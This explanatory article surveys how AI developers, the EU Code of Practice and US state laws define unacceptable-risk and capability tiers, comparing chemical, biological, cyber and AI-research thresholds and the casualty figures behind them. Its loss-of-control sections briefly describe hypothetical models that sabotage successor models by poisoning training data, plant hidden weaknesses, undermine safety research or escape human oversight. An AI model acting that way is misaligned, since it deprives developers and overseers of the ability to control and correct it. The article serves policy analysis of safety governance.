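# Unacceptable-Risk Tiers for AI Models: How Capability Thresholds Are Justified by Mass-Casualty Harm

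## What an unacceptable-risk tier is

An unacceptable-risk tier is a level of dangerous capability at which an AI model's developer would judge its risk unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable models set these tiers in safety frameworks, which are public documents that also describe the tests the company runs, the safeguards each tier requires and how the company decides whether to proceed with a model. A tier usually describes something a model could do or help a person do, such as build a biological weapon. Many tiers also mention a scale of harm, often hundreds or thousands of deaths. The companies choose the wording and levels themselves, although since 2025 EU law has given them reasons to set out their tiers in a particular form.

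### Risk and three kinds of threshold

In this field, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from an international standard, and the EU's AI Act defines risk similarly. The definition excludes benefits, which are considered later, when someone has to decide how much risk to accept. Some risk always remains. In one of the paper's examples, a company that releases a model could be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor uses the model's instructions to acquire a biological weapon. Severity can be expressed as a number of deaths, a sum of money, or a dangerous event, such as the acquisition of that weapon, without specifying the number of casualties.

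A threshold is a value, set in advance, above which extra safety measures become necessary. Three kinds are used for AI models, and they differ in what they measure and what they are useful for.

A compute threshold measures the amount of calculation that went into training a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that comes from the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor proxy for danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The independent experts who drafted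 the EU's rules for these models assumed that the rules would bind about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of those rules, the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 mark within a few years. This is a minor problem for a filter but would be a serious defect in a rule about which models a company may release.

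A capability threshold is a specified ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt once a model has it. Developers can test for such abilities, at least roughly, and what a model can do tracks danger more closely than the size of its training run. Koessler and colleagues therefore see capability as the natural trigger for safeguards. But capability is only one part of risk. If a model could guide a novice through making a weapon, the risk would also depend on how many people would try, how many of them would fail anyway, and how many others would die if one succeeded.

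A risk threshold addresses those questions directly because it limits likelihood and severity. Older industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds ideal in theory, but they find estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. So they advise companies to set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly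 on the capability thresholds.

When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies had mostly skipped the first of those steps. Several had named capabilities that would be too dangerous to release without protection, but none appeared to have stated clearly what likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. The researchers concluded that it was unclear whether the capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level.

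Risk managers use the broader term "risk acceptance criteria" for the conditions under which an organisation will accept a risk. These criteria include risk thresholds, capability thresholds and other kinds of rules, such as the requirement that a risk be as low as reasonably practicable or that a plant use the best available technology. On this view, compute thresholds are not acceptance criteria, since they only select models for scrutiny. The EU's rules are built around risk acceptance criteria.

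### What "unacceptable" means

In nearly every framework, "unacceptable" is conditional. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has published a template that developers can adapt. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, describes an unacceptable tier as a level at which the risk would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures". For example, before a developer builds a model that reaches the cyberattack tier, it must have strong protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Before it offers the model to outsiders, it must check the identity of anyone who wants the advanced hacking abilities and monitor for misuse. Once those measures are working, it may sell the model.

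A tier seldom amounts to a ban, though it can come close. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, gives two partial examples of tiers. One concerns a model that could completely automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. The developer would first need security at level SL4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The draft notes that such security did not yet exist, so this condition works as a prohibition until someone builds it.

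The other example had no condition. It described a model that sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data and planting hidden weaknesses in the code that runs them, and the developer had to keep any model from ever reaching that tier. The treatment seems to be stricter because sabotaging the next model is already the harm, and no later safeguard makes it acceptable, whereas a developer can restrict access to a model that is able to attack computer networks and check its users' identities.

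### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

The idea took its present form in 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched specific model capabilities with specific safety measures, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework. Both policies were voluntary. The British government recommended risk thresholds in a policy paper that year, but the paper gave only high-level guidance, as Koessler and colleagues note, and each company could set its own thresholds.

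On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organisations joined later.

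The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Their central promise, as recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company was to explain how it had decided on its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models came to the thresholds. If a model met or passed a threshold, the company would continue only if it judged that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below that threshold. If no safeguard could achieve that, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

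Later frameworks had to clarify what "staying below the threshold" meant, because the signatories could define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, or other factors. Safeguards can keep a model below a risk threshold because they lower the risk, but they usually do not bring it below a capability threshold. A model that can help a novice make a nerve agent still has the knowledge after the developer adds filters and identity checks. These measures reduce the chance that someone can use that knowledge. A company with capability thresholds must therefore also judge whether its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough. The Seoul text left that judgement to the companies and set no figure for how much risk was too much.

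Governments made a similar promise at the same summit. The UK government (2024) announced that 27 nations had agreed for the first time, in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, to develop shared risk thresholds for the most advanced AI, including for models that could help build biological or chemical weapons.

The company commitments were voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them but said regulation would have to accompany them. He later chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU's Code.

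### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, but it does not specify in detail how. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in final form on 10 July 2025, is meant to supply that detail. Companies that sign the Code ("signatories") agree to write a safety framework, which must contain systemic risk tiers.

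The main provision, Measure 4.1, requires signatories to define tiers of model capabilities for each systemic risk they identify. They may add other measures to the tiers, such as estimates of risk or the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Without an unreached tier, the framework would give no warning of what comes next, so developers have to add tiers as models improve. Signatories may use another kind of acceptance criterion only where tiers do not suit the risk, and never for the four risks the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

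The signatory must also describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why that method keeps each risk, and all the risks together, at an acceptable level. It must apply the criteria with a safety margin that allows for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests failing to draw out its full abilities, and users finding ways around the safeguards. The framework must set out in broad terms which safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when the company expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. Signatories go ahead with a model only if they find the risk acceptable.

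The Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number. A company can therefore comply without stating how many deaths, at what probability, it would consider unacceptable.

The final Code also defines the compulsory tier differently from the third draft, from March. The draft required at least one "unacceptable systemic risk tier" for each of the main risks, a tier at which the company considered the risk unacceptable, particularly without safeguards. Measure 4.1 of the final Code instead asks for a tier that the model has not reached. Because this tier is no longer defined by a judgment about risk, a signatory could in principle place it at a level that it would not call unacceptable. The separate duty to justify the acceptance criteria as a whole is the obstacle to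 doing so.

The draft let companies define tiers by any combination of capabilities, harmful outcomes, scenarios, expected harm and numerical estimates of risk. The final Code requires them to use capabilities and makes the rest optional. The draft also required a detailed account of how each tier related to a harmful outcome, for example through a scenario. The final Code still requires scenarios for every risk, but under Measure 4.1 companies must justify that their criteria keep risk acceptable. That is arguably more demanding, though it gives companies more freedom in how they make the case. An earlier draft had gone further than both versions and called for tiers on a fixed scale that would be comparable across companies. The drafters had removed that requirement by March, so two companies' tiers need not match.

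The older phrase remains in METR's original template, which followed the third draft. When METR (2025) revised the template for the final Code that November, it titled the new section "Risk tiers".

### The Code's legal status

The Code is voluntary, so a provider can decline to sign it and show by other means that it meets its binding duties under the Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. However, the Code's own objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

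Signing the Code does change how the European Commission supervises a company. The Commission told providers in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that for signatories it would focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. The duties themselves have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

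### The AI Act's "unacceptable risk" category

"Unacceptable risk" has another meaning in discussions of the AI Act, where it commonly refers to the practices that Article 5 prohibits. One example is social scoring, in which an AI system rates people on their behaviour or character and they are treated unjustifiably as a result. The prohibitions apply to what someone does with an AI system, however crude or advanced it is, and apart from some narrow exceptions, no safeguard makes a prohibited practice lawful.

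A tier in a safety framework depends on what a general-purpose model can do, whoever uses it, and adequate safeguards normally make the model acceptable. The Act's categories are also not risk thresholds in the sense used above because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, their boundaries do not rest on stated levels of likelihood and severity. A model could be in a developer's highest tier for biological weapons even if nobody uses it for a practice that Article 5 forbids. A simple scoring program could violate Article 5 although its capabilities are far below those of any tier.

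## How developers word their tiers

Developers usually define a tier for weapons misuse in one or two dense sentences. These definitions are easier to compare when split into five elements: who the model helps, what baseline that help is measured against, what task the person is attempting, how much the model helps, and what harm could follow. If a definition omits one, people can disagree about whether a model has reached the tier.

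METR's template includes a useful example of a tier for chemical and biological weapons, with a written justification. METR does not present the wording as its view of an ideal framework.

### METR's tier for chemical and biological weapons

In the first version of the template, from April 2025, METR places a model in the tier if it can give "expert-level, interactive guidance" that "significantly increases the likelihood of success" for non-experts trying to develop, acquire or deploy chemical or biological weapons. The weapons must be "capable of causing mass casualties (>100 deaths)".

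METR's definition covers a model that significantly increases a non-expert's chance of successfully developing, acquiring or deploying a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR does not define "non-expert", which could mean someone with no scientific training or a trained chemist who has never worked with bacteria. The tier is broad because a model could qualify by helping with deployment alone. A weapon able to kill more than 100 people counts even if a typical attack with it would kill fewer. The definition does not specify the tools or date against which to measure the increase.

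METR opens its four-sentence justification by saying that such a model could "dramatically reduce specialized expertise barriers" in developing these weapons. This supports the tier's criterion for how much a model helps, but "dramatically" is stronger than the tier's "significantly", so METR is giving a reason to worry about a larger effect than the one that triggers the tier. METR also mentions only development in this sentence, while the tier covers acquisition and deployment too.

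METR then writes that success currently takes specialised knowledge, tacit skills (the kind people learn by practice) and substantial resources. This description of current conditions supplies the baseline that the tier lacks. A chatbot can explain a procedure and perhaps correct a user's technique, but it cannot provide the resources, such as money for a laboratory. The sentence establishes that non-experts face barriers now, but does not specify how far a model would have to lower them.

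The choice of actor depends on METR's claim that a model in this tier could "effectively transfer expertise" to people without specialised training. If non-experts mostly fail for reasons other than a lack of expertise, or if a model cannot pass on expertise in conversation, its guidance would make little difference. METR gives no evidence for the claim, which is reasonable in a template, but a company that adopts the tier would need to support it.

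Only the last sentence is about deaths. METR leaves radiological weapons out of the tier because it expects few deaths even from a successful attack. That explains why one class of weapon falls below the threshold, but not why the threshold is set at 100. METR's reason also relies on the deaths it expects from a successful attack, while the tier is defined by the deaths a weapon is capable of causing.

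When METR revised the template in August 2025, it dropped the label "Justification", kept the four sentences almost unchanged and added a fifth. The new sentence excludes nuclear weapons on the grounds that nuclear material is extremely difficult to acquire and AI models could not remove that bottleneck. Nuclear weapons would easily meet the death count, unlike radiological weapons, which the template excludes because they would cause too little harm. Like the definition of risk, the tier takes both severity and likelihood into account. A weapon belongs in it only if the weapon could kill many people and a model could make a real difference to someone's chance of getting or using it.

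### From a description to a test

The final EU Code requires measurable tiers, and METR's August revision shows one possible result of a developer trying to write them. In April, the cyberattack tier described a model that could independently carry out attacks with "the sophistication and scale typically associated with nation-state cyber operations", for no more than human experts would cost. Testers would struggle to check a model against that description because state operations vary widely and governments keep most of the details secret.

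In August, METR kept the cost condition, replaced the nation-state comparison with "damaging cyberattacks" and added a test. A model reaches the tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Testers must first "elicit" the model by trying to draw out its full ability, for instance with good prompts and tools. Two separate teams could run this test and compare their results.

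The more precise tier also measures something different. Eight hours is one working day for a median expert, far less work than a state operation. Yet METR's explanation of the tier hardly changed. It still refers to attacks that "currently require teams of skilled human operators", which fits the April wording better than the eight-hour test. METR partly closed this gap in November 2025 by adding a second cyber tier for multi-day campaigns, with challenges that would take the median expert 40 hours. None of these cyber tiers mentions deaths. In its April scenarios, METR measured harm mainly in money. One example is a self-spreading worm that causes $10 billion to $100 billion in damage.

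For the chemical and biological tier, METR instead kept the definition and tied it to three existing models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Each developer had decided, as a precaution, that its model might have reached the company's own equivalent of the tier. METR presumes that any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) has also reached the tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, suggests otherwise.

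A developer can apply this rule quickly, but the rule rests on judgments that three companies made out of caution, while uncertain about their own models. It also covers only biology, although the tier includes chemical weapons. In April, METR had warned that benchmark scores do not clearly indicate a model's capacity for real-world harm. A developer that follows the rule learns whether its model resembles the three named ones, but not whether a non-expert would succeed in making a weapon.

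### The chemical and biological tiers of five developers

The table below breaks five developers' current tiers into the same elements. The tiers come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April; version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*; and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June.

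OpenAI's text dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was working on a new version. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the top tier for cybersecurity.

| Tier | Actor | Baseline | Task and amount of help | Consequence |
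|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | People or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Stand in for a world-leading specialist in designing and deploying a new weapon | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
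| OpenAI: High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat | More likely and more frequent terrorist attacks |
| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Existing tools, such as those of 2021 (a rule for all categories) | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat unaided | Possibly millions of deaths |
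| Google: tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | Material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm |
| Google: critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta: outcome 1 | Actors with low or moderate skill | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | "Substantially contribute" to the spread of known weapons | Medium-impact weapons |
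| Meta: outcome 2 | Highly skilled actors | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | "Substantially contribute" to the spread of weapons equivalent to known agents | High-impact weapons |
| Meta: outcome 3 | Highly skilled actors | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | "Substantially contribute" to developing biological weapons with new capabilities | High-impact weapons |
| xAI | Users whose prompts show intent to pursue such weapons | None | No capability level | Weapons of mass destruction |

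Anthropic and OpenAI define weak actors by their training, while Google defines them by their resources. A rich group without scientists could therefore fall under Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower tiers, and a skilled biologist with little money could fall under Google's. OpenAI's "novice" must have a basic technical background, but METR's "non-expert" could be a complete beginner.

Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent and sorts models by how much they could contribute to them. A model is "High" if its release could substantially contribute to any of these scenarios. It is "Critical" if continued development could do so, or if release would "uniquely enable" a scenario and no safeguard could contain the risk. A model that helps amateurs with a known weapon and one that helps a skilled team design a new pathogen could both be "High".

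xAI describes no level of chemical or biological ability at all. Its models apply stronger safeguards when a user's prompts reveal an intention to develop or use weapons of mass destruction. The trigger is what the user asks, so the safeguards do not change at any stated level as the models become more capable. xAI writes that it reviews "risk tiers" before it accepts a remaining risk, but it does not define them in its published account of the risks. It may do so in an unpublished document, since companies sometimes publish only a summary of the framework they use for regulators. Until it publishes them, outsiders cannot judge whether a model is near one.

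The developers use different baselines, which could change whether a model reaches a tier. Suppose a novice had a 1% chance of making a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, and four successive models each raised that chance by one percentage point. The fourth model makes success five times as likely as it was in 2021, but it raises the chance only from 4% to 5% compared with its predecessor, which a developer might call insignificant. A baseline that moves with the market can therefore miss the accumulated effect that a fixed baseline captures. OpenAI's baseline (the tools of 2021) and Google's (a world without generative AI) are both fixed. Anthropic uses 2023 as its baseline for novel weapons, so any help that the best models of that year already gave does not count. It names no baseline for non-novel weapons.

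None of the five companies specifies a number of deaths in its lower tier. Google's definition of its critical level uses the phrase "additional expected harm", which combines likelihood and severity. That makes it the closest of these definitions to a risk threshold, but Google gives no figure for "severe", the word that separates its two levels.

For its framework as a whole, OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, repeats the High and Critical definitions for biological and chemical threats almost word for word as Tiers 2 and 3. But it covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. One capability can satisfy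 both figures, since a known weapon might kill dozens of people or thousands. Still, OpenAI kept the same capability line while the casualty figure changed by more than a factor of ten, which suggests that it did not derive the line from either number.

### Why novices and experts have separate tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a lower tier for models that could help people with basic training and a higher one for models that could help experts or well-funded teams. METR suggests adding a similar tier to its template, for models that could raise experts to the level of leading state weapons programmes. Anthropic had a threshold of this kind in March 2025, for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs".

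One reason is that novices and experts need different things from a model. A novice lacks knowledge that many specialists already have, and a model can learn much of it from existing text. An expert has that knowledge, so a model must contribute something rarer to be useful. Accordingly, Meta's examples of the relevant abilities for actors with low or moderate skill include explaining technical information to a non-expert audience, while those for skilled groups developing new biological weapons include designing and carrying out work with specialised biological design software. Developers can therefore expect models to become useful to novices first.

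The two tiers also address different parts of the risk. There are many more novices than experts, and a model that helps novices mainly raises the number of attacks with known weapons. OpenAI describes the harm at its High tier as a greater "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. At the Critical tier, OpenAI is concerned with severity, because a single successful attack with a new agent that spreads easily and kills many of those it infects could cause millions of deaths.

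Safeguards also differ. Google reasons that the actors who would gain most from a model at its critical level are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. Anthropic recommends much stronger security for its novel-weapons tier, partly because a well-funded team might be able to steal them.

The EU Code requires developers to define a tier that their models have not yet reached, so a company whose models have passed the novice tier has to define another. METR added a note to this effect in August 2025.

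A model could reach the higher, expert tier before the lower, novice tier, because the two don't measure a single scale of ability. It might be excellent at designing new molecules but poor at guiding a beginner through laboratory work. METR treats help for novices and help for experts as separate risk scenarios that may each need a tier. The user's expertise matters less as models do more of the work. OpenAI's Critical tier, for example, covers a model that can engineer or synthesise a biological threat without human intervention.

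### Tiers for AI research and loss of control

Most frameworks also have tiers for models that could greatly speed up AI research or escape human oversight. The actor in these tiers is usually the developer or the model, and the baseline is often the developer's past rate of progress.

In its August template, METR places a model in the research tier if it can complete, with 50% reliability, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. OpenAI's High tier covers models that are as useful, compared with 2024, as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical tier in several ways, one of which is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Google's highest level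 covers models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

Anthropic considers its threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible major cause. Doubling the speed means two years of progress in one. If an ordinary year brought a ninefold gain from larger training runs and better algorithms combined, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

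The loss-of-control tiers are less settled. METR describes a model that could sabotage critical work inside an AI company, for example by undermining safety research or giving successor models harmful goals without anyone noticing. Google sets a level at which it can no longer rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control.

Casualties are a poor fit as a justification for the AI research tiers. With weapons, a developer can at least trace how a model's help could lead to a weapon and how many people that weapon could kill, but AI research doesn't lead to one particular event. METR justifies its research tier by the risk that AI might advance faster than governance and oversight could follow, and that models with other dangerous abilities might spread. OpenAI similarly says that its oversight would no longer be enough to find and reduce new risks. In both cases, people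 would be less able to prevent other harms, and the number of deaths would depend on which harms followed.

Anthropic describes the consequence as a change in probability. Its tier for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Meta defines the outcomes in this area as failures of control, without reference to casualties. In these failures, a company can no longer evaluate a model's safety before release or monitor its behaviour in use. Meta chose this definition because many of the eventual harms may be impossible to foresee. Its justification depends on the assumption that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI system stopped performing as intended, and Meta offers little support for that assumption.

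A developer may worry about automated research because it could lead to deaths, but that does not help the developer choose a threshold. No casualty estimate gives METR a reason to set the threshold at a doubling of research speed instead of a tripling. OpenAI tracks a category of capability only if it has a plausible path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It included self-improvement even though it described the harmful consequences as "hard-to-predict".

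### What "significantly" leaves open

METR's weapons tier defines how much help is too much only by the word "significantly". Anthropic uses the same word in its lower tier, OpenAI uses "meaningful", and Meta uses "substantially". None of the three gives a number. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks models that can provide "significant capability uplift".

These words leave open whether a developer should measure uplift as a ratio or a difference. A model that raises a person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 makes success ten times as likely, but adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. One that raises the chance from 20% to 40% only doubles it, but adds 20 points. If the weapon and the number of attempts are the same, the second increase adds more than 200 times as much risk. A company that measured uplift as a multiple would still rank the first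 increase as worse.

A researcher might also read "significantly" in the statistical sense, as an effect too large to be explained by random variation. Even a trivial improvement would pass that test in a big enough study. A developer also has to decide whose chance of success the term applies to, because a model could help the average novice little and the most talented 1% of novices a lot.

Google and Anthropic have partly avoided the problem of grading uplift. Google considers whether the uplift results in harm on a severe scale, though "severe" is also vague. Anthropic's novel-weapons tier covers models that could replace a world-leading specialist whom a team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps hundreds. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier version referred to assisting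 "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic made the change in May 2026 and called it a clarification. The new test looks harder to meet, because a model can be of real help to a team without replacing its best scientist.

A general standard, unlike tests specified in advance, lets a company use the best evidence available when it has to decide. In 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance, arguing that they could miss new risks or be too cautious compared with the real threshold of concern. Its most accurate tests were also changing too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. But under a general standard the company also decides what the standard means, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. Regulators would face the same difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026),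 commenting on a proposal for US federal rules, pointed out that even cyber and CBRN capabilities lack agreed methods of evaluation, and that the proposal relied on the term "severe risk" without defining it.

Anthropic has been fairly open about its uncertainty over where to set thresholds. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The company later explained that it chose this trigger partly to have "some threshold" while it worked out what the threats were. In 2024 it concluded that these abilities did not call for those safeguards, and it reduced the threshold to a checkpoint that prompted more testing. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic states that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

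Anthropic has had more visible trouble defining its threshold for automated research than any of its others. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. Anthropic has at least put numbers on this tier, a doubling of progress and a fivefold limit on cost. The tier for novices and known weapons, which concerns a more familiar danger, still uses the word "significantly" instead of a number.

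## Why the line is set at mass casualties

Developers and legislators have chosen thresholds ranging from 50 casualties to a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, and they give reasons for few of them. A death toll still seems like the firmest part of a tier, because "more than 100" leaves less to argue about than "significantly".

### The figures in use

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets one of the lowest lines. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder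 or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a human directs at every step with a model's help therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

An earlier draft of the bill, as summarised by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. In September 2025, the same committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed the many ways in which legislators had since narrowed the bill to meet opposition, such as dropping independent audits. But legislators also halved the casualty threshold, which brought more risks under the law.

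New York also lowered its figure, from 100 people to 50. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally applied to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor then agreed to replace much of it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the 50 people. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's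 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois has adopted a virtually identical definition, which takes effect on the same day.

Anthropic compares the consequences of its novel-weapons tier with those of COVID-19 but gives no number. Countries have reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization, which estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. Because the comparison is with the pandemic's "consequences", a weapon that killed fewer people but did similar damage to economies and public life might also qualify. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its plain meaning instead of adopting the legal definitions, and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. The company deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

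| Document | People | Money | What the figure decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's template | More than 100 deaths | None | Which chemical and biological weapons the tier covers |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Which capabilities the company tracks |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in losses | Which harms the document covers |
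| Anthropic's novel-weapons tier | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Part of the same comparison | Which weapons the tier covers |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage | Which risks a developer's published framework must cover |

The thresholds differ partly because they have different uses, as the last column shows. A state can set a low threshold if it only requires companies to describe how they handle risks above that level. A company that promises to withhold a model or stop developing it when the threshold is crossed has more reason to set a high one.

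The SB 53 and OpenAI thresholds also imply different exchange rates between casualties and money. SB 53 treats 50 casualties as equivalent to $1 billion, or $20 million each. That is not far from the roughly $13 million that the US Department of Transportation uses as the value of preventing a death when it assesses safety rules. OpenAI's thresholds are vaguer, but if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, each casualty corresponds to $100 million. On that reading, OpenAI's threshold for purely economic harm is much higher, relative to its casualty threshold, than SB 53's.

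### How often attackers have killed 100 people

Attackers have rarely killed 100 or more people with a chemical or biological weapon, and in the clear cases the attackers were governments. Iraqi forces killed an estimated 3,200 to 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. Estimates of the deaths from the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, range from about 300 to the US government's figure of 1,429.

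There is no well-documented case of a terrorist group or lone attacker killing more than 100 people with a chemical or biological agent. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon, and 751 people fell ill but none died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, counting victims who died years later. Anthrax sent through the US mail killed five people in 2001. More than 900 people died at Jonestown in 1978, most of them from poison, but that was murder and suicide within a cult.

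The various lines would classify these attacks differently. The Tokyo attack killed far fewer than 100 people, but METR's tier would still cover help with the weapon, because the tier depends on what a weapon could do and the Ghouta attack showed that sarin can kill more than 100. The Tokyo attack would probably cross California's line too, since accounts usually put the severely injured at about 50. The anthrax letters infected only 22 people, but one FBI estimate put the total damage above $1 billion, though how much of that would count as property damage is a legal question.

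The record of past attacks is weak evidence about what a model would change. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, and it still killed far fewer people than it hoped to. The death toll alone doesn't show whether the main obstacle is practical know-how, in which case a patient expert adviser might have made a large difference, or whether secrecy, organisation and luck matter more, in which case advice would have helped little. Death tolls also depend partly on which weapons attackers choose. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people without chemical or biological weapons, and most terrorists have found guns and explosives easier to use.

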